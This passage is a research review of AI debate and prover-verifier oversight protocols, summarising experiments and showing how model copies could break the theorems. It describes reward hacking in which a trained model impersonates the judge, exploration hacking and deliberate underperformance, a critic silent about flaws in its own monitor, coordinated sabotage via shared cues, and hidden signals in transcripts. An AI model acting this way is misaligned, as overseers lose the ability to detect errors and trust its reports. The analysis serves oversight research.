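A better judge or a better prompt raises the score for consultancy but hardly changes the score for debate. About half of debate's original gain of 0.14 over consultancy came from a prompt that made the smaller judge reject correct solutions. The remaining 0.07 is still substantial, but it shrinks when the judge is as capable as the debaters, which is when an engineer would need the least help.

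In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's own. The judges were in effect relying on the critic's ability to spot errors. This worked because the critic gave its honest assessment, and its mistakes were mostly accepting bad solutions rather than inventing flaws in good ones. The experiment doesn't show how the same judges would respond to a deceptive critic.

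### Do more rounds help?

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. On the pairings where debate helped, 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same, and the scores did not differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pair, the score was 0.846 without rebuttals and 0.833 with them. On the other two pairings, the critic did not help with or without rebuttals.

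Earlier experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and language-model judges did best after one or two. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. Consultancy, however, improved with more rounds, perhaps because further questions made the judge more skeptical of the consultant.

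Questions from the judge have not helped in debates either. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as people who read a finished transcript. Language-model judges did worse when a model questioned the debaters. This is surprising, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges could stop whenever they liked but lost a little of their score for each extra round. In a quarter of the debates between humans that judges got wrong, the judges had stopped after the opening statements, which the debaters wrote without seeing each other's. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round. These mistakes don't prove that rebuttals would have prevented them, because the judges may also have stopped early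 in many debates they got right.

### Advisers who do not hear each other

Two studies from 2026 tested double consultancy. Elasky and colleagues included it to find out whether debate helps only because it uses two models instead of one. Two copies of a model each wrote a solution and defended it without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on each.

On the larger Qwen pair, a second consultant changed the score from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and on the smaller pair it lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. So on the pair where a critic raised the score by 0.14, an equally capable model that defended its own work gave no detectable gain. Elasky and colleagues call this test preliminary and did not run it on the logic puzzles.

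*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favorable to isolation. The experiment used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two different models disagreed and one of them was right. The two models acted as advisers, each defending its own answer over five turns. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which found the right answer less than 20% of the time on their own.

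| Protocol | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger adviser's answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two advisers at random. Double consultancy beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, with the largest gaps on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set. A weak judge may find two separate explanations easier to follow than five turns of rebuttals.

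Jiang and colleagues propose *disagreement resolution* as an alternative to debate. The advisers look for the point on which they disagree and may change their minds. They reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the GPT-4o-mini judge then accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the judge contributed almost nothing. The protocol depends on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that the advisers are honest, because two advisers who both preferred a false answer could agree on it.

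Neither study tests the theorem on isolated provers, because the theorem relies on related questions and the judges asked none. They read two speeches, and speeches by isolated advisers may differ for many reasons other than lying. A closer test would question two copies separately about the same parts of a program and reject the program if their answers conflicted.

### Why the missing effect of rebuttals does not contradict the theorems

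The theorems on rounds are about growth with problem size, so an experiment on problems of a fixed size can't confirm or refute them. Such an experiment can show whether rebuttals help a particular judge with particular debaters. For programming problems, the theory gives little reason to expect rebuttals to help.

A critic can refute a false claim about a program in one message by naming an input on which it fails, as with the rule against double payment. Debaters need rebuttals when the first objection leaves a disagreement that is still too large for the judge to check, as with the count of primes below $2^{100}$. The programs in CodeContests+ and the grids in ARC-AGI-2 are small enough for the judge to read in full.

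The debates are also structured differently. The theorems require the debaters to narrow their dispute to a single step, but nothing in the experiments forces them to, and the judge reads the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Each extra round therefore gives the judge more to read, which may be why the weakest judges got worse.

A rebuttal also lets the proposer defend a correct solution against a critic's attack. Elasky and colleagues' critics seldom attacked correct solutions, because they were neither told to nor rewarded for it. The theorems are about provers who would attack them whenever doing so increased their reward. To test whether rounds matter, researchers would need problems that grow while the amount the judge can read stays fixed, and critics rewarded for making the judge reject correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals could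 still be useful in training even if they change no verdicts at test time.

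## Experiments that train networks to play the protocols

The theorems describe players who have already found their best strategies. A language model that has never practised a protocol may play it badly, even if it is able to play it well. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten recent models could prove true claims to fixed verification algorithms. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 25 of the 36 cases that took one message and 21 of the 40 that took several rounds. Yet the test included only cases that this same model could complete within ten minutes when shown a reference solution. In 8 of the 40 multi-round cases, it chose the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in following the protocol.

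For most questions about an AI system's work, nobody can write a verification algorithm in advance. Researchers therefore use another network as the verifier, and train the provers, the verifier or both.

### Proof systems as equilibria

Hammond and Adam-Day trained both. Their framework covers seven protocols. In the table, *T* is a number of rounds that can grow with the problem, and the verdict counts as a round.

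| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Single prover | 1 | 1 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Isolated provers | 2 | 1 | *T* | NEXP |
| Single prover, zero-knowledge | 1 | 3 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Isolated provers, zero-knowledge | 2 | 3 | *T* | NEXP |

Anil and others (2021) introduced the one-message protocol, and Wäldchen and others (2024) introduced the Merlin-Arthur classifier, in which two provers compete. In the zero-knowledge versions, a second verifier is trained to learn more than the verdict from its conversation with the prover, and a third is trained to imitate that conversation without the prover's help. If the imitation is good enough, the second verifier can't have learned anything beyond the verdict from the conversation.

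Training needs a number for each player to minimise. Let $e_{\text{true}}$ be the verifier's chance of rejecting a true claim, taken for whichever true claim gives it the most trouble, and let $e_{\text{false}}$ be its chance of accepting the most troublesome false one. With a single prover, the losses are

$$\text{verifier: } e_{\text{true}} + e_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{prover: } e_{\text{true}} - e_{\text{false}}.$$

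The prover is trained to get the verifier to accept everything, while the verifier is trained to judge correctly. If the verifier is an engineer checking programs, her loss is the rate at which she rejects good programs plus the rate at which she accepts bad ones. She has a loss of 1 if she accepts every program, rejects every program, or tosses a coin. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the two error rates add up to less than 1, because repetition can then separate true claims from false ones.

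If a problem has a valid proof system, the valid systems are provably the same as the approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. The verifier must commit first because soundness has to hold even against a prover that can adapt its strategy to the verifier's.

For two isolated provers with the same loss, the theorem is the same except that the equilibrium must be *correlated*, meaning that the provers choose their strategies together and may share a random signal, as the definition of isolation allows. Suppose both provers now answer "no" to some question, but the verifier would accept a faulty program if both answered "yes". Neither gains by switching alone, so a training method that adjusts one prover at a time might never expose the weakness, even though soundness has to cover the case where both switch.

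Neither theorem shows that training will reach such an equilibrium. To get closer to one, Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. They also suggest updating the prover faster than the verifier, so that the verifier always faces a near-best reply. Their experiments leave out some of these methods.

### Matching graphs

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, small networks trained by reinforcement learning had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes had the same structure. The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it couldn't do this reliably by itself.

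Verifiers that could question a single prover over several rounds learned the task almost perfectly. Accuracy did not improve with one message, with debate or with two isolated provers. Hammond and Adam-Day's explanation is that a verifier with one prover can solve the task easily by picking a random node in one graph and asking the prover for a similar node in the other. If the prover can always find one, the graphs probably match. The verifier can't ask in the one-message protocol, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

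Complexity theory doesn't explain these failures. In principle one message is enough, because the prover can list which node corresponds to which. Adding a second isolated prover never makes a protocol less powerful, because the verifier can ignore one prover and question the other. These protocols were powerful enough for the task, but the networks didn't learn the strategies that use that power.

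The verifier's size also affected how much a prover helped. Small verifiers couldn't learn the task even with a prover's help. Hammond and Adam-Day compared each verifier with one that received random messages, and found that the prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but was large enough to learn to query the prover.

### Finding bugs in programs

In the second experiment, which is closer to the problem engineers face, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human solutions to each of a set of Python exercises and had GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed only seven characters. The verifier, also GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a given program met its specification. GPT-4o played each prover.

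The researchers trained the provers and the verifier with eight rounds of *expert iteration*. In each round, the models held many conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the models on the successful conversations collected so far. For the verifier, a conversation was successful if its verdict was right.

Every protocol modestly improved on a verifier trained alone. The single-prover and isolated two-prover protocols gave the largest improvements, about 11% each. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The isolated two-prover protocol did best on this measure.

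Part of the 11% reflects a problem with the training method. Both the verifier trained alone and the one in debate started out reluctant to accept programs. Such a verifier is right mostly when the program is buggy, so most of its successful conversations end in rejection, and training on them makes it more reluctant. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this with *stabilised* expert iteration, which replaces some of the verifier's verdicts with the right answer, and a smaller share of them as training goes on. The verifier trained alone then became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little, with some rising and others falling. The protocols' lead over it must therefore have shrunk. Worst-case performance improved under every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

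These results don't follow the order of the complexity classes. A single prover matched two isolated ones fairly closely on average accuracy, although two isolated provers reach NEXP, which theorists believe is larger than PSPACE. The single prover also beat debate, although both reach PSPACE. The isolated provers' lead on worst-case performance fits the theory, but it is one result on one dataset. Debate's results changed under stabilised training, which suggests that such comparisons depend heavily on the training method. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the verifier asked the two provers related questions, without which isolation adds no power.

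### Training with a single message

In protocols with little interaction, the prover writes one solution and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Anil and others first trained networks this way on yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and others (2024) extended the training to school mathematics, with a "helpful" prover that tries to write convincing correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that tries to pass off wrong ones. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues add that people with little time also found the solutions easier to check.

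Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that Kirchner's prover lost accuracy, reaching 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by training a solver to find the right answer and then a translator to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check. In their small test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a prover trained to do both jobs at once got 22.3%. They note that this combined prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. They didn't measure whether people found the translations easier to check.

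Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their game give a translator that keeps the solver's answers and a verifier that is complete and sound. But the proof assumes that some verifier can classify every solution perfectly. Such a verifier could check any solution even if the prover had no special training, so we can conclude little from the theorem about a verifier that is too weak for the task. The original one-message game has a related weakness. Anil and others proved that its equilibria match valid proof systems, but only for a restricted set of strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day found that without the restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium.

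### Learning to debate by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters and kept the judge fixed. As in several of the experiments without training, the debaters could read a story and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had first fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with whatever argument it was reading.

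At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each. Without using the correct answers, training then made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

After training, the model won 67% of its debates against the checkpoints, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant the same way also made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted 70% less and repeated themselves.

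Arnesen and colleagues also measured how much of debate's advantage comes from the debaters hearing each other. They compared four ways to present the arguments and averaged the judge's accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
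| Double consultancy: a consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate and consultancy differ by nine points, but debate and double consultancy, which gives the judge both sides without rebuttals, differ by only two. Most of the nine-point difference therefore comes from giving the judge both sides. Even the remaining two points may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained with an opponent and the consultants had not. Single-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge made no use of them. They suggest that an opponent may matter more during training, where it makes tricks such as repetition less rewarding.

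### An opponent during training

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind supports that suggestion. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), which rewards a model based on another model's judgment. The usual problem with this method is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

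They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, Bob writes a critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins and Bob's is the rest, so their rewards are strictly opposed, although one network plays both roles.

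| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of about two points matters less than Bob's effect on the rest of training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and more than halfway through training, nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Stable accuracy is valuable because people who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

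The experiment also gives some evidence that extra rounds help. With the ordinary judge, letting Alice reply to Bob made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues had found without training. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, accuracy held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. The weakened judge with a reply was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge without one. A reply plausibly helps most when the judge can't work out the answer itself.

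The debates looked little like those in the theorems. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Bob's critiques had to be between 50 and 150 words long. In earlier trials without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think that training for debate will usually lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They describe a concurrent experiment in which a critic also learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections, though the accuracy of the solutions still rose.

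In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty doesn't matter, since only Alice's first answer is used after training. They compare him to a lawyer who argues the case as hard as possible whatever the facts. This is reasonable as long as the judge can recognize bad objections. If it can't, Alice's reward depends on luck or on pleasing the judge, and a limit on Bob's words may also keep him from explaining a subtle error.

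Rewards influenced how the models played more than instructions did. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she ended up about as accurate as usual. An instruction to be honest or hostile therefore does not reliably predict how a model will play after training.

### Training a prover and an estimator

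Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, where the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator gives a probability for each. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims were often barely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

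Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way networks learn, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover's behaviour hardly changed in this training run, so the experiment doesn't show what a prover that did respond to the incentives would learn. Guan and Hou list the size of the models and the shallow debates among the limitations. A better test would start with a model that can already split claims sensibly.

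### Average performance and worst-case guarantees

All these experiments trained for average reward, but soundness is about the worst case. Even Hammond and Adam-Day's worst-case measure can miss serious failures. Suppose a faulty program gets past the verifier 80% of the time, far above the one-third that soundness usually allows. The measure would count this as a failure only if it happened in all ten runs, and the chance of that is only about 11%. The measure also uses only the provers that trained alongside the verifier, and another prover might exploit a weakness that they never found.

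A direct test of soundness would keep the trained verifier fixed and train new provers only to deceive it. One-message training already includes a version of this test, because in each round Kim and Lee train a fresh sneaky translator against the latest verifier. The translator in the second round still found convincing wrong solutions, but it needed more training to do so than the one in the first round, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

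The models were also small or old by the standards of December 2026. A stronger prover would be better at finding the honest strategy that the theorems rely on, but also better at finding flaws in the judge. Only Hammond and Adam-Day trained isolated provers, and their strongest model was GPT-4o, so there is very little evidence about how a more capable pair of provers would use a plan made in advance.

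## Which assumptions implicit coordination breaks

Two copies of one network can match each other's behaviour without exchanging a message, because they have the same weights and often read the same instructions. Only some of the theorems still hold under this implicit coordination. Claims below without a named source are derived from the theorems and are not published results.

### Plans made in advance

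The theorems on isolated provers already allow for shared weights. In the clause-variable game, prover A gives the values of a clause's three variables and prover B gives the value of one of them. The provers may agree on every answer beforehand and share random numbers. A network's weights, prompt and random seed determine its answer to every question, so sharing them is equivalent to agreeing on the answers beforehand. Copies that run on ordinary computers share no entangled particles, so the proof already covers any advantage they have.

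Shared weights can even help honest provers to answer from the same satisfying assignment, which two models from different developers might fail to do.

But the verifier has to ask the right questions. The clause-variable game tests both whether A's values satisfy the clause and whether the two provers agree. Suppose the engineer only asks two copies whether a function can pay a cancelled claim, and trusts the answer if they agree. Copies that share a false belief or prefer the same lie will pass every time. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the strength of the theorems doesn't carry over to their trained networks, and a verifier that has learned only to check for agreement would be an example.

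### When a prover knows the other's question

Isolation fails if either prover learns what the verifier asked the other. When the provers are copies of the same network, this could happen through a shared memory store, a log that both can search, or a verifier that pastes one prover's answer into its next question to the other.

Suppose every assignment fails at least a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses, and B learns A's clause with probability $\lambda$ in each run. When B knows the clause, it can work out A's answer and match it, so the provers pass. When it doesn't, the usual limit of $1 - \delta/3$ applies. Their overall chance of passing is therefore at most

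$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{3}\right) = 1 - (1-\lambda)\frac{\delta}{3}.$$

The provers can reach this limit if their best assignment fails exactly a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses. A always gives values that satisfy its clause, changing one planned value if necessary. B follows the planned assignment unless it knows the clause, and then it makes the same change as A. A doesn't need to know whether B has learned the clause.

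For $\delta = 0.1$, the verifier needs the following number of independent runs to catch the provers with 99% probability.

| Chance that B knows A's clause | Chance of passing one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | about 136 |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | about 274 |
| 0.9 | 99.7% | about 1,380 |
| 0.99 | 99.97% | about 13,800 |
| 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

So occasional leaks slow the verifier down, and it fails only if a leak is certain in every run. However, the table assumes that leaks occur independently in each run. Repetition doesn't help if a single fault, such as a memory store left on by mistake, would expose the questions in every run. If there is a 50% chance of such a fault, the provers pass every run at least half the time, no matter how many runs there are.

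Even one bit sent from B to A can let the provers pass every time on a formula that no assignment satisfies. An example is the earlier formula with three variables and eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations. If B can tell A whether B's variable is $x_1$, A changes $x_2$ when it is and $x_1$ when it isn't, and the provers always pass.

A protocol can tolerate a small leak if its error without the leak is very small. Provers who leak $\ell$ bits could instead have guessed them correctly with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the leak multiplies their best chance of passing by at most $2^\ell$. If isolated provers can defend a false claim with probability one in a million, a ten-bit leak raises this to at most about 0.1%. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) uses error reduction to show that isolated provers keep their power under a bounded leak. If the leak is longer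 than the verifier's questions, the provers are no more useful than a single prover.

### Predictable questions

A prover that can guess the question doesn't need a leak, and language models are bad at choosing questions at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time.

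Suppose a verifier picks one of 100 clauses by number, choosing clause 42 in 78% of runs and spreading its other choices evenly. The provers can prepare an assignment that satisfies clause 42 and fails ten of the others. The verifier then picks a failed clause in about 2.2% of runs instead of 10%, so it needs about 620 runs instead of 136 to reach 99% detection. The provers don't need to learn anything about each other's questions during the protocol.

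Using provers from another developer helps little here. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that 7 was the most common choice between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition. A prover's own most common choice is therefore a good guide to the verifier's.

A better remedy is for the engineer to draw the random numbers herself and keep them secret until she sends each question. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), powerful models can produce good random numbers if they run code or work through a generator's steps in writing. But code often sets a fixed seed, which produces the same numbers whenever the program restarts, and only the stronger models reliably follow instructions about the seed. The engineer can only draw from a list, though, and there is no list of all the open-ended questions she might want to ask about a program. The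 scheme by Zhang and colleagues that mixes follow-up questions with random checks also needs a complete list.

### Debaters who want the same verdict

Debaters may read each other's messages, so leaks between them do no harm. Debate depends instead on their goals being opposed.

In the single-step check on a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, the judge checks only the gate that Bob names. If he wants her to accept a false claim, he names a gate with no error, and she accepts after reading 23 bits. A judge who suspected this could check a random gate instead, but if only one gate were false, she would find it only about once in a million debates.

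Bob may also side with Alice on only some questions. False claims about those questions then pass every time, and repeating the debate doesn't help because the same network still has the same preference. An average score could easily hide this problem. For example, a critic would do very well in most tests if it found nearly every bug in ordinary code but stayed silent about flaws in the software that monitors it.

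The usual remedy is to train the debaters with zero-sum rewards, so that Bob gains whatever Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume this kind of training. Once the system is in use, however, their scheme runs the debate without human feedback and trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. By then, training may no longer correct him if he fails to object. Zero-sum rewards give him a reason to object during training, but they can't guarantee that he will object to a kind of claim that never came up then.

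Opposition can also be weak even when the debaters have no common aim. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes transcripts in which the debaters copied each other's arguments almost verbatim instead of checking them independently.

Cooperation can help when debaters must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some problems, opposed debaters can never learn to give the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. But the cooperating debaters in this theorem share the goal of finding the truth, so the result gives no reason to trust two copies of a model that share some other goal.

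### Shared blind spots

Even strictly opposed debaters fail if neither can see the flaw. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of programs. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. If the mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the joint miss rate follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

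Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.136$, so both checkers miss the same 13.6% of the flaws. The second checker catches only 32% of the flaws the first one missed, compared with 80% if their mistakes were independent.

Models from different developers may have less correlated errors, but making each model more accurate can help more. With one of their two methods, Gorbett and colleagues measured a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families. In the example, a change of that size reduces the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each checker's miss rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the joint rate to 6.8%. So the engineer shouldn't accept a much less accurate critic just because it comes from another company.

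She can also ask one model to do the same task in two ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming specifications into formal languages, then measured how often two translations contained the same error. Using a different language for each translation lowered this rate from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another, but most of the shared errors remained.

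Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both checkers about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers look like correct ones. Checkers trained to be consistent will mostly make this second kind of mistake, so the test works worst on them.

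Shared blind spots are a problem in debate because the judge relies on Bob to tell her where to look, but not in the clause-variable game, where the verifier can test the answers against the formula.

### Copies under cross-examination

Cross-examination requires each copy to answer from its question alone, so that each question has one fixed answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of a model or, to save compute, asking the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. In practice, the answers can also depend on chance and wording.

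Random variation in answers mainly hurts the honest debater. In the earlier test for inconsistency, the judge asked ten copies about each of a clause's three variables and ruled against Alice if any two disagreed about a variable. If each copy of an honest Alice independently gives the planned answer 99% of the time, she passes only 74% of the time. If the judge allows one stray answer per variable, she passes almost 99% of the time, but the upper bound on a dishonest Alice's chance of getting away with a false claim rises from 0.3% to 3.2%.

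Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, doesn't remove all variation in its output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, alone and in batches of different sizes. Compared with the prompt run alone, the output differed from the 58th token onward in a batch of eight identical prompts, but was the same in batches of 32 and 128.

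*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round after each addition, and that the order of the additions depends on the batch size. The resulting tiny differences can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible variation near 0 or 1. A copy that is confident of its answer will therefore usually repeat it, but in borderline cases an honest debater may contradict itself because of what else the computer was processing. Running each copy alone on identical hardware would remove this source of variation but be slower.

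Wording is a bigger problem because a dishonest debater can exploit it. In the floating iceberg example, a copy that is asked only whether "displacement" includes the air has to commit to one meaning. If the question begins "you said that displacement increases, so ...", the copy can tell which step is being challenged and choose the meaning that makes that step true.

Each term can then have a different answer for each step, so the answers no longer form a table with one entry per term. This is the same as $\lambda = 1$ in the clause-variable game. If the judge names the clause when she asks about a variable, Alice's copies can satisfy every clause even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

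The judge can limit this by using a fixed template, asking questions in random order and mixing in some about undisputed steps. But a question with too little context may be hard to answer. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgments varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A model asked about an isolated phrase may have the same difficulty, and the judge could then mistake its confusion for a lie.

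### What training must have achieved

The debate theorems assume that both sides play well, so anyone relying on them must show that training produced such play. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what this would take in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims:

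1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

For the first claim, the developer can observe that further training brings little improvement. This shows at most that small changes no longer help either debater. A very different strategy might still do much better. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They describe this as mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They don't yet know how to guarantee that a model isn't doing it.

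The second claim depends on stable arguments, human judgments without large systematic errors, and a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues also leave the evidence for stability blank.

Using one network for both players makes exploration hacking harder to notice. Suppose the network can expose a certain kind of false claim but never does so when it plays Bob. Alice then never loses by making such claims, so training doesn't discourage them. Both players' scores level off, as they would if there were nothing left to learn.

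Models can hold back in this way. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones.

Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice and training Bob further against her as a test. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But if Bob starts from the same network as Alice, he may hold back for the same reason, so it would be better to repeat the test with a critic that starts from a different network.

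Training can also miss the equilibrium without any strategic behaviour. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant *d* greater than 1, there is a problem that debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which they can make on the order of *dk* mistakes if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, a learner can limit the mistakes caused by *k* wrong labels to about *k*, plus a term that grows more slowly. A judge with a low error rate can therefore train debaters whose error rate is much higher.

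Implicit coordination affects the fourth claim most directly. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same session. If the bad actions occur independently, only about one session in nine million will contain ten or more. But the agent could behave perfectly in nine sessions out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would be the same, and the sabotage would succeed in 10% of sessions. Copies of the agent don't have to exchange messages to do this, because they can all react to the same cue, such as a particular research topic.

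Bad actions could also accumulate across sessions. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the agent's data centre after each session, which removes stored messages. In a post version of the sketch, UK AISI point out that the agent might still coordinate across sessions because they run on the same underlying system.

As a further safeguard, Buhl and colleagues propose debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently missed 20% of false papers, five debates would let through about 0.03% of them. But if all five missed the same papers, they would still let through 20%.

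### Hidden information in transcripts

A debate can reach the right verdict and still carry information unrelated to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this for the noisy-judgment version of doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice states the probability that each next entry in the argument is "yes". Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to convey whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. She raises all her probabilities by a small amount $\Delta$ if it did and lowers them by $\Delta$ if it didn't.

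If $\Delta$ is small enough, Bob can't show that any single probability is wrong, and Alice wins about as often as she would without the signal. But the small shifts add up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues prove that the hidden information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a limit set by the reader's initial uncertainty. The proof assumes that no entry is almost certain to be "yes" or "no".

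With the published constants, Alice can leak information only slowly. Even if the program has a Lipschitz constant of 1, she can safely shift her probabilities by less than 1/2,400, so she needs millions of rounds to convey about one bit. But in a debate in ordinary language, she can convey a whole bit each time she chooses between two equally convincing arguments.

Hidden information is a particular concern with copies of one network because a copy may recognise a code that it would have chosen itself, without the prior agreement two strangers would need. The protocol's own messages can break the isolation if a judge quotes Alice's answer in a question to an isolated copy, or stores the transcript where later copies can read it. Holland and colleagues recommend checking how much information transcripts disclose as well as whether the verdicts are correct.

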